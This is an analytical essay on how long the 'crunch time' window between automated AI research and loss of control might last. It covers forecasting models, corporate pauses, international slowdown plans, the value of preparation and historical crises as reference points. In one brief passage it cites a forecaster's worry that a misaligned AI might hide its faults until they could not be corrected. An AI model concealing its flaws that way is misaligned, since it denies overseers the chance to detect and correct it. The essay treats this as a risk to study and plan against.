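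The form of a model determines how forecasters estimate that input and what else they allow to slow progress. The AI 2027 forecasters worked backwards from a guess about how long people would need for the first stage, while the later model uses past rates of improvement and treats chips for experiments as a separate need. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, counting computing power as part of the research effort raised the estimate from 17 months to more than 23 years. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about the value of particular inputs. That is a good reason to study model form first, since forecasters can't agree on a number until they agree on how to measure it. But even if they settled on the later model's form, they would still be unsure whether doublings get faster, which has a 38% chance in that model.

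### What has been checked

The AI Futures Project has compared events with AI 2027's predictions. Kokotajlo reported in April 2026 that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if this continued. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted a superhuman coder 23 months later. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028.

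The comparison doesn't support stretching the window in the same way, from 13 months to 20. Every event checked so far comes before the superhuman coder, when people still do most of the research and companies are adding chips and staff quickly. The window's length depends on how well AI does research with a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips. Even if events followed AI 2027 to the month until the superhuman coder arrived, takeoff could then take ten years because research taste improved slowly. Takeoff could also be over in weeks even if the superhuman coder arrived years late.

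In 2025, the AI Futures Project found that its AI 2027 model of the run-up did not properly allow for research getting harder, and that a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Fixing these and other problems moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, a bigger change than new evidence had caused. Coding progress in early 2026 then moved the date a year and a half earlier. The errors affected estimates of when the window would start, but forecasts of its length rely on similar judgements and have had less scrutiny. Kokotajlo trusts the newer model less on takeoff than on timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that the whole field lacks resolved forecasts, which would show whether events a forecaster gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

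The first evidence about the window's length could come from the earliest speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland predict that AI software research will go five times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, but this doesn't test the prediction, because Anthropic had not built a superhuman coder and METR measured overall progress. If a company does build one and finds a speed-up of 2.5, and all the later speed-ups are also half as large as predicted, every stage will take twice as long as predicted. Researchers could measure that first speed-up early in the window. But the speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 apply to a stage that might last only two months, so the window would be almost over by the time anyone had measured them.

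## How far the length can be extended by choice

Most estimates of crunch time's length describe what would happen if nobody slowed down. Chan and colleagues assumed in their 17-month estimate that a company puts all its AI labour into building better AI, and Ajeya Cotra called her twelve-month estimate the default path. People could lengthen crunch time, as Cotra defines it, by choosing to move more slowly. She told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about AI want the transition to take about ten years.

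How much time people can gain depends mostly on who agrees to slow down. One company acting alone can slow down only until its nearest rival catches up. A law binding every American company would let them slow down until Chinese companies caught up, and only an agreement between the United States and China could remove that limit.

### What a four-month lead can buy

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and drops to half speed while the rival carries on as before. After eight months, the leader has made four months' worth of progress and the rival eight, so they are level. The leader has reached that point four months later than it would have at full speed.

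The gain is the same however much the leader slows down. The rival would draw level after four months if the leader stopped completely, and after 16 if the leader ran at three-quarter speed. Either way, the leader would end up four months behind its original schedule. In general, a leader with a lead of L months that runs at a fraction s of its old speed stays ahead for L/(1 − s) months. Each month it loses 1 − s months of progress, for a total of L. The same holds if progress is accelerating, as long as the rival follows the leader's original schedule four months late. A company that expected a window of twelve months could stretch it to at most 16 without falling behind.

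The leader can still choose when to use the extra time. The best moment is probably when its AI is very useful for safety work and people can still control it, although the company may not recognise that moment. *Slowing AI* notes that a lead used up now is not available later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave a reason for not having slowed down earlier. He thought that studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. They might learn even more from the first AI that can automate research, which is a reason to save some of the lead for it. But a rival may overtake the company while it waits.

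The example also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, which is often wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they learn from American models, reuse methods that Americans have already proven, and pick up ideas that leak out. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. If the rival in the example slowed to three-quarter speed when the leader slowed to half speed, it would need 16 months to catch up, and the leader would gain eight months instead of four.

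### Moving labour, waiting and capping computing power

A company can also make a partial pause by moving AI labour from capability research to protective work. In Chan and colleagues' growth equation, halving the research labour makes every stage 2^λ times as long. With their λ of 1.40, a twelve-month window would become almost 32 months. Ho and Whitfill warned that this λ may be unrealistically high, and with a λ of 1 the window would be 24 months. If experiments depend mainly on chips, so that λ is only 0.47, the window would be between 16 and 17 months unless the company also moved half its experimental computing power. All three exceed the 16 months that a four-month lead allows, so a rival that kept all its labour on capability research would overtake the company.

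Another option is to delay using each new model for research. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) puts the wait at about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for security and safety research.

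If a window contained four generations of AI, a 60-to-90-day wait after each would add eight to twelve months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than two months. These are upper limits, because a company could continue its research with the older model while it waited.

The same wait would matter more if AI development sped up. If a company could build a successor in two weeks, a 60-day wait would make each generation take about five times as long. Toby Ord showed that runaway growth in discrete steps requires generations to keep getting shorter, which a fixed wait would prevent. However, the rule wouldn't cover improvements that don't involve a new model, such as better tools. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

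Governments could instead limit how much computing power companies use for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. A company that had been using 40% for research would have to halve that share. If its total computing power was growing 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending on computing did from late 2022, the cut would set its research computing back by about six months. After the cut, its research computing would grow as fast as before.

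ChinaTalk argues that American companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than people expect, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing as the last. That should reassure anyone worried about the American lead, but it also means that limiting computing power would gain less time.

Some limits on AI development would reduce the leading companies' advantage more than others. According to *Slowing AI*, a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 arithmetic operations would let other companies catch up, while making computing power more expensive would slow everyone by a similar amount.

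### What the United States could gain alone

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to improve alignment. In a passage Zilan Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei accepts that the democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. According to Freedom Bunker, he said in November that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. By his figures, the United States could gain at most a year by acting alone, and two years would require a longer lead or China's cooperation.

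The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder wants tighter controls on chip exports, stronger protection against model theft and, as the last of his three steps, coordination with authoritarian governments. The slipstream effect, in which Chinese companies slow down when American companies do, could also help. If American companies were six and a half months ahead and dropped to half speed, and Chinese companies fell to three-quarter speed, the gain would be 13 months.

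Qian doubts that any lead would feel long enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead keeps growing, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against slowing down.

### An agreement between states

The most detailed plan for a long extension is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

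The deal would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others could check that it was doing so. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

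AI would keep improving each year until the mid-2030s, when it would match top human experts. The countries would then hold it at that level. On Cotra's definition, the window would therefore last roughly five years, and the slower approach to it would take up the rest of the decade. If alignment were still unsolved, the countries could keep holding AI at that level indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, partly because a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them.

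The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. His median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which gave negotiators about two years as of late 2026.

Other proposals limit how capable AI can become instead of how fast it develops. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning superintelligence until developers can build it safely. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News'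 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A limit on capability doesn't set an end date, so the window would last as long as governments enforced the limit.

By the autumn of 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had shown much interest in a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

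### The pauses of 2026

Companies have so far slowed down for weeks at a time. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic then postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no safety incident caused it, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on security and alignment is too slow.

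Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. Cotra had feared that companies would never make such a shift. Anthropic began this one before AI had automated its research, but it hasn't said what share of its AI labour or computing power it also moved.

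A six-week delay would make a twelve-month window about 12% longer and use up about a third of a four-month lead. The real delay was probably shorter, because smaller-scale research continued and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time. One company can therefore pause at least one part of its work for six weeks.

None of these pauses took place in the window as Cotra defines it. A company whose AI could do all its research might be making years of progress in a few months, so a six-week pause would lose it far more progress. Anthropic's rivals did not stop either, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could check its future delays, which outsiders could not do with this delay.

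Delaying the release of finished models doesn't slow the growth of AI's abilities, as ChinaTalk points out. It may help to preserve the lead over China, because Chinese companies have fewer new models to learn from. But a company could go on using its unreleased models for research, and the public would know less about how close the window was. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result.

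Delay is also expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors match it, so every lost week matters. Investors seemed less worried about a delay in training. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the six-week delay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

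### The case against slowing

Rivals are only one reason to object to a long delay. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many more people would die during a long delay. Plan A would give up less than its length suggests, since it forecasts that the economy would roughly double every year during the slowdown. It also forecasts that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, so some people might think even this pace is too fast.

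Governments or companies could also abuse the controls. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to shut out competitors. *An International Agreement* concedes that its treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but considers the present course riskier. An intelligence explosion could also concentrate power, since a few executives or one president might control the most capable AI workforce. Plan A tries to reduce both dangers by making companies publish their research and letting others catch up with the leaders. It would still depend on regulators being willing to overrule the companies, and it lists excessive deference among the ways it could fail.

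The most serious objection is that a slowdown might end suddenly. Kokotajlo warns that if countries agreed not to automate AI research and the deal later collapsed, they would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, a window that would have lasted twelve months would start years later but last less than four months with ten times as much computing power, and about five weeks with a hundred times as much.

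Plan A's remedy is to make the build-up reversible, so that if the deal broke down, the countries would destroy the data centres built since it began. Neither government seems likely to destroy its newest data centres just as its rival starts racing again. If neither did, the years of delay would have been worthwhile only if people had used them to prepare for a much faster restart.

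## How the value of preparation depends on the length

A short crunch time makes preparation more important for jobs that people can finish in advance, because they could start and finish very little once it began. People who expect a short crunch time often conclude this about preparation in general. But if part of a job has to wait until crunch time, a short enough one would end before anyone finished that part, and the early work would protect nobody.

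### A job with a lead time

Suppose a government wants enough masks for every essential worker, in case AI helps someone make a pandemic virus. Building a factory takes 12 months and making the masks takes another six, so a government that has prepared nothing needs 18 months. Crunch time here is the window Ajeya Cotra defines, from the automation of AI research to the loss of control. For simplicity, this example treats the masks as useless until the whole stockpile is ready.

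A government that starts preparing when the window opens gets its masks 18 months later. If it has already built the factory, it gets them after six months. If it has also made and stored the masks, they are ready on the first day. The table shows how much of the window the masks would cover.

| Length of window | No preparation | Factory built beforehand | Masks stored beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
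| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 18 months | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 24 months | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 60 months | 70% | 90% | 100% |

The value of preparing is the improvement over the "no preparation" column. For the factory, the improvement is zero for a six-month window, 50% for 12 months, 67% for 18, 50% for 24 and 20% for 60. For the stored masks, it is 100% for any window up to 18 months, 75% for 24 months and 30% for 60.

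The same calculation works for any job that takes L months, of which people can do S beforehand, in a window of W months:

- If W is no longer than L − S, preparation adds nothing, because the remaining work outlasts the window.
- If W is between L − S and L, preparation adds 1 − (L − S)/W. Without it, the job would never be ready in time.
- If W is longer than L, preparation adds S/W. The job would get done anyway, and preparation brings it forward by S months.

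The common claim holds for the stored masks, whose value never rises as the window gets longer. But the empty factory is worth most when the window lasts 18 months, the time the whole job takes.

The claim also depends on measuring protection as a share of the window. In months, the factory adds nothing in a six-month window, six months in a 12-month window and 12 months in any window of 18 months or more. The stored masks add six months in the first case, 12 in the second and 18 in the third. Neither figure falls as the window gets longer. Months are the better measure if each month of crunch time is equally dangerous, and the share is better if the total danger is the same however long the window lasts. Most people who worry about short windows seem to assume something like a fixed total, since AI would pass through the same dangerous levels of ability however fast it went.

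Some work only has to be finished by the end of crunch time. A method for checking whether a much more capable AI is honest may be useless until such an AI exists, and then essential. If developing that method also took 18 months, and people could do 12 months of the work beforehand, the early work would determine whether they finished in time only if crunch time lasted between six and 18 months. If it were shorter, they wouldn't finish even with the early work, and if it were longer, they would finish without it.

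### Finishing one job or starting several

If the window lasts six months, the first 12 months of advance work on the masks add no protection, because the government still has at least six months of work left when the window opens. Each of the next six months of preparation protects people for another sixth of the window. If the window lasts five years, every month of preparation adds one month of protection.

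A planner who expects a short window should therefore do fewer jobs and finish them. If the planner has 18 months to spend and expects a six-month window, it is better to finish one 18-month job than to split the time equally among three, which would leave each a year from completion. With a five-year window, the total gain would be the same either way, 30% on one job or 10% on each of three.

Planners rarely know the length, though, and the best choice can change with the probabilities. Suppose a team has only 12 months to spend before the window opens. It could build the mask factory, or it could train hospital staff to clean and reuse the masks they already have. The training takes the full 12 months and protects half as many people. Scoring full protection of everyone for the whole window as 100, the gains are:

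| Length of window | Factory | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 50 |
| 12 months | 50 | 50 |
| 24 months | 50 | 25 |
| 60 months | 20 | 10 |

If the window will last either six or 24 months, the factory is the better choice unless the chance of a six-month window is more than one in three.

Real forecasts can fall close to such a threshold. Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that the window lasts under a year and a 60% chance that it lasts under three. His markers differ from Cotra's, but his probabilities can serve as an example. If windows of six, 24 and 60 months represent his three ranges (under one year, one to three years, and over three years), training scores 26.5 and the factory scores 23. If nine months represents the shortest range instead of six, the factory scores 33 and training still scores 26.5. Lifland's forecast doesn't specify where within the first year his 30% falls,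 so it can't determine which option is better.

The team might do better to shorten the work that would remain. If better machines let the factory make the masks in four months instead of six, the masks would cover the last third of a six-month window instead of none of it.

The opening date is uncertain as well. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast implies that the window will open in about two years. If it opened in six months instead, the government would have a half-built factory and a year of work left. This uncertainty favours projects that become useful in stages. For example, a government could buy masks for nurses first and for bus drivers later, and any masks it had bought when the window opened would protect someone.

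### Lead times that AI can't shorten

AI labour might do in weeks what takes people a year, so a job's lead time could shrink when crunch time begins. Preparation is worth less for jobs that AI would speed up greatly.

Suppose a health agency wants a system that spots new diseases from hospital records. Writing the software takes 12 months and persuading hospitals to share their records takes six. During the window, AI writes the software in one month, but hospital boards still take six months to agree, so the lead time falls from 18 months to seven.

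The agency has six months to prepare for a window it expects to last six months, and the value of that preparation depends on which part it does first. If it uses the time to get the hospitals to agree, only the month of software work is left, and the system runs for five of the window's six months. If it writes half the software instead, it saves about two weeks, but the window closes before all the hospitals have agreed, so the system never runs during the window.

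The example fits Cotra's advice to do now whatever AI will help with least, such as building stockpiles. She told 80,000 Hours that getting the public to accept an idea may also be something AI will help with little. One example is a treaty to slow AI down and use AI labour for protection in the meantime. She thinks such an idea takes years to become familiar enough that officials would think of asking AI to work out the details.

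If she is right, a campaign for such a treaty that starts from nothing is unlikely to succeed in a window of about a year. Someone who expected a ten-year window could wait to start. But they would have to be sure the window would last ten years, and that may depend on the treaty.

Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect physical defences to lag. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves and spread on their own, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and inject them one at a time. In cybersecurity, defence might keep pace with attack because both are mostly digital. Preparation for a short window should therefore lean towards biology and other physical dangers, unless defenders are slow to adopt AI. Cotra fears that governments will be slower to adopt it than the companies they regulate, because small pieces of red tape make it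 harder for them. Clearing that red tape would also take a long time, so it would need to start early.

Laws can have lead times too. Chan and colleagues want governments to activate previously prepared measures as evidence comes in. A law already in force, with requirements that begin when companies report a certain level of automation, has almost no lead time left. A draft bill is more like the empty factory, because it may still need months of debate.

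### Early work on the wrong systems

A safety test written for today's AI may not work on the systems that matter during crunch time. Suppose a team completes an 18-month programme to develop such tests just as crunch time begins, but half of the work turns out to be useless and takes nine months to redo. The value of its preparation can be measured as the share of crunch time in which tests are available only because the team prepared. If crunch time lasts six months, that share falls from 100% to zero. If it lasts 24 months, the share falls from 75% to 37.5%. A wrong guess about future systems does the most damage when crunch time is short, because the team has no time to correct it.

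Some safety researchers think present experiments are worth doing even though they are poor stand-ins for the ones that matter. They expect about 90% of the real work to come between the day a company trains its first catastrophically dangerous model and the day it starts using that model internally. Few safety researchers will have access to the model, perhaps far fewer than now work in the whole field, and each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars. Researchers' time would be so scarce that months of work now could be worthwhile even if it saved only days or hours then.

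Suppose a company will hold its new model back for only 30 days, and its safety team needs 40 days to test it. If the team works for 90 days beforehand, building the testing tools and practicing with them, the tests will take 28 days. That preparation saves only 12 days of testing, but it lets the team finish before the model goes into use.

On this view, early experiments are useful because researchers learn which technique to try first, though the exact scores mean little. Researchers also end up with software they can reuse and learn which colleagues are good at which kind of work.

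One good objection to the value of preparation is that researchers who have spent years on misleading experiments may reach crunch time confident in wrong ideas. That could be worse than having no ideas, because they might skip the test that would have found the fault. Another is that the moment between training and use may never come in a recognisable form, if companies keep adding parts to a system that gradually becomes dangerous. The first objection applies less to tools than to conclusions. A program that runs a thousand tests overnight saves time whichever tests turn out to matter, so long as it can run on the new system.

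### When the length is itself a choice

The masks example takes the length of the window as given, but governments might extend it. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers how long to delay when safety work keeps reducing the risk but about 170,000 people die of ordinary causes every day in the meantime. He counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, could cut death rates to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

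Like the value of the empty factory, his optimal delay peaks between the extremes, when safety progress is intermediate to slow. A short delay is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Even the longest delays are mostly under ten years unless the starting risk is very high.

Work that makes safety research faster would usually shorten the delay that Bostrom recommends. But if safety research would otherwise make almost no progress, the same work could lengthen the delay by making it worthwhile to wait. Someone who cared about future generations as well as living people would put far more weight on avoiding catastrophe and would probably accept longer delays in both cases.

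### Direct work now or later

Long before researchers argued about the length of crunch time, they were asking when to do safety work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared the value of an hour of work at different dates. He thought that specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, an effect he called nearsightedness. Early work might address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or mainstream researchers might do it anyway. Later researchers would also have better tools.

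Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a movement's direction or learning a skill helps for longer if it happens sooner. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, although growth slows once the easiest people to persuade have joined. Ord also included research whose steps must be done in sequence, but he was least sure about this kind, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

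He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most direct research on particular risks to the decades after. He based that advice on surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, 25 to 35 years away. The decade he meant ended in 2024. For anyone who expects the window to open in the next few years, his reasoning now favours direct work, because it is much easier to see what the systems will be like and new recruits have little time to contribute enough to justify the effort of finding them. Serial work is also more urgent than he thought if the window might last only a year.

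Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, numerically compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 years. Almost everyone then thought AI was more likely to arrive in the later period, but he noted that much more work would also go into preparing for it.

His model starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is, which could take anywhere from ten researcher-years to ten million. He argued that the chance of success therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much at 100 researcher-years as at 1,000. So the value of extra work on a scenario is the scenario's probability, multiplied by how relevant present work would be to it, divided by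 the total work it will receive.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these quantities from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI.

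He then made the opposite assumption about growth, that 1% more work today keeps the field 1% larger for ever. In that case, the value of extra work depends on how much work each scenario has already had. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much as early AI, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work aimed at late AI came out about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and leaned weakly towards doing more for early AI.

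Only five to eight people answered each question, and they disagreed widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and 153 with the highest. The results also depend on when AI is expected to arrive. If early and late AI were equally likely, which is closer to many forecasts in 2026, the median answers would favour early AI by 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second.

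The same reasoning applies to the length of crunch time, because a short window, like an early one, leaves other people less time to do the work. Suppose a six-month window is a quarter as likely as a five-year one, and people would do a tenth as much safety research in it. Extra research equally relevant to both would then be 2.5 times as valuable for the short window.

This seems to contradict the mask factory example, in which the factory was useless in a short window. But a factory produces nothing until it is built, and people know roughly how long that takes. Nobody knows how much more research alignment needs, so each extra month has some chance of being enough to finish it. The common claim about short windows is therefore stronger for research of unknown difficulty than for a project that takes a known amount of time, unless people can finish the project beforehand.

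### Spending money early or saving it

A funder can also hold its money until crunch time and spend it all then. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder that controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. The funder can buy research, or influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance that advanced AI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

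The S-shape combines the two patterns above. At the bottom of the curve, extra spending achieves little until a lot has already been spent, as with the factory. Towards the top, returns diminish. In the model, a funder with a tenth of the money saves at first so that it can reach the steep middle later, and one with ten times the money spends at a much higher rate.

Cook and Corlouer found that the best spending rate was usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year. AI risk funders were spending 3% or less. The highest rate was for a funder who thought that advanced AI would probably arrive by 2030 and that making it safe would be hard. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best schedule improved the model's measure of success by about 39% in the most favourable case and by under 2% in the least favourable.

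They also added a "fire alarm", a signal from which the funder learns exactly how far away advanced AI is. With six months' warning, during which the funder could spend 10% of its money, the result was 36% better than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% better. Because the two cases differ in both time and money, we can't tell from them how much the extra six months alone helped.

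In the model, the alarm raises the best rate of spending beforehand, probably because of what the model assumes about the alarm period. Doubling the money a funder spends on research in that period yields only about 3.5% more research, because few people would have access to the important systems and most of the work would have to be done one step after another. Doubling the research that exists when the alarm sounds makes work during the alarm period 23% more productive. On those figures, a funder should want to reach crunch time with a lot of research already done, even if it has less money left.

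In a second version of the model, the funder builds up skills, people and trust, and then uses them on direct work that loses its value quickly. Cook and Corlouer call this "crunching". For a funder who expected advanced AI around 2030, the best strategy in the model was to use between 5 and 10% of its capacity this way each year, with the most crunching some time after the single most likely year for AI to arrive. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this counterintuitive result was a reason to reject the model. The peak comes late because the forecasts in the model have a long tail, with more than half of the probability falling after the most likely year, and because the funder's capacity is still growing then. The result does show that the model takes little account of warning signs, which in reality would give a funder much better evidence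 by then.

The model's inputs are about 40 weak estimates by Cook, who reports thinking about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer. In the model, spending can't delay AI, and nobody outside the funder's control does any safety research. Savings were also riskier than the basic version assumed. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted among sympathetic donors belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. In a later version, where the funder's capital could fall as well as rise, the recommended spending was about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards.

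The most important assumption for crunch time is that money buys little research once the alarm has sounded. Cotra expects almost the reverse. In 2025, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries, and she expected that within a few years most of it might go on AI labour, which a funder can buy in bulk. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a user who expects capable AI tools can set the returns higher. The case for saving therefore depends on whether the leading company will sell its best models during the window. If it will, a short window is a reason to hold money ready; otherwise, the money would have been worth more earlier.

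Even a funder with the money and the access could run out of time. At Open Philanthropy, a junior staff member usually had to persuade a manager, who had to persuade someone more senior, through as many as four layers. Cotra thought that spending a billion dollars on automated research would need a different process, but did not know what it would look like. Rob Wiblin imagined himself hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Funders can agree on what evidence they would act on, and who may approve the spending, without knowing anything about the AI systems of 2028. Like stockpiling masks, this preparation can be finished now, so it would be worth most if crunch time were short.

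## Past crises of weeks or months as a guide

No company has fully automated its research, so nobody has seen how people behave when that happens. We do know how governments and armies have behaved when they had only days or months to act. Forecasters call a group of past events similar to a new one its reference class. For example, a builder can estimate how long a kitchen will take from how long the last twenty took, instead of adding up the steps in the plan. This works well for kitchens because there are many of them and they are similar.

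The choice of class often decides the answer, as it does for the two camps that Ajeya Cotra described in the debate over AI and economic growth. Someone looking for parallels to crunch time could likewise find crises that went well or badly, whichever they wanted, so it helps to set a rule before looking at the outcomes. An event belongs in this class if it meets four conditions:

- It had a recognisable start and end.
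- It lasted between a few days and about a year.
- Many lives, or much of the economy, depended on it.
- Leaders faced decisions that they could not put off until it was over.

The rule excludes climate change, which has been developing for decades, and the Manhattan Project, which took about three years. Because it excludes anything much longer than a year, the cases are no evidence about how long crunch time would last. They can only show what people managed to do when they had that little time.

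### Three crises between states

The July Crisis of 1914 began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, and ended on 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* counts this as five weeks of decisions. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in the first week of July, but most other governments did not see how serious the danger was until 23 July, 25 days into the 37-day crisis, when Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. Britain and Russia asked Austria for more time, and Austria refused. Germany turned down a British proposal for a conference. The Tsar cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on 29 July, then ordered it again the next day.

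Every army had mobilisation plans because nobody can improvise the assembly, feeding and transport of a large force (Seligmann 2019, *Pre-war Military Planning*). The German General Staff prepared new mobilisation orders every year. In a memorandum of 29 July 1914, its chief, Moltke, pressed the chancellor to mobilise against Russia first (*The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). On 1 August the Kaiser signed the order to make ready for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*).

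That same day, a telegram from London suggested that France might stay out of the war, and the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east. According to HistoryNet, Moltke told him this was impossible, because the arrangements had taken a year and nobody could alter them. HistoryNet adds that staff officers had once drawn up an equally careful eastern plan but stopped updating it in 1913, so the army had only one deployment ready.

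The Battle of Britain lasted from 10 July to 31 October 1940, about 16 weeks. Germany needed to defeat the Royal Air Force before it could invade, and Britain resisted with an air defence system that had taken five years to build. In February 1935, engineers near Daventry showed that they could detect a bomber by the radio waves it reflected. By the outbreak of war in 1939, about twenty radar stations watched the coast, and telephone lines carried their reports to control rooms that directed the fighters. The RAF began practising this kind of control in 1936, before most of the stations existed, using other signals in place of radar.

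In May 1940, France asked for more British fighters. Hugh Dowding, who commanded the RAF's fighters, warned the Air Ministry that if they were used up in France, Britain would lose the war too, and the government kept most of them at home. Factories raised fighter output from about 260 in April to nearly 500 in July. Pilots were harder to replace, and the RAF cut the last stage of their training to two weeks. German mistakes also helped, above all the switch of the main attack from the airfields to London on 7 September.

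Britain had gained some of its time to prepare by making concessions to Germany at Munich in September 1938, when only five radar stations were on watch and one squadron had started to receive Spitfires. Historians still debate whether the delay helped Britain overall, since Germany was rearming too, but it did let the RAF finish its air defences.

The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. Aides showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. The first missiles had arrived in September, the same month the CIA advised that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send any. American spy planes did not photograph western Cuba, where the first sites were, between late August and 14 October.

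Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days. On the first day, most of his advisers favoured an air strike. By the time he spoke on television, he had chosen a naval blockade, which stopped further deliveries and left the other options open. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision forced on them within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The two governments had no direct line, and one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated.

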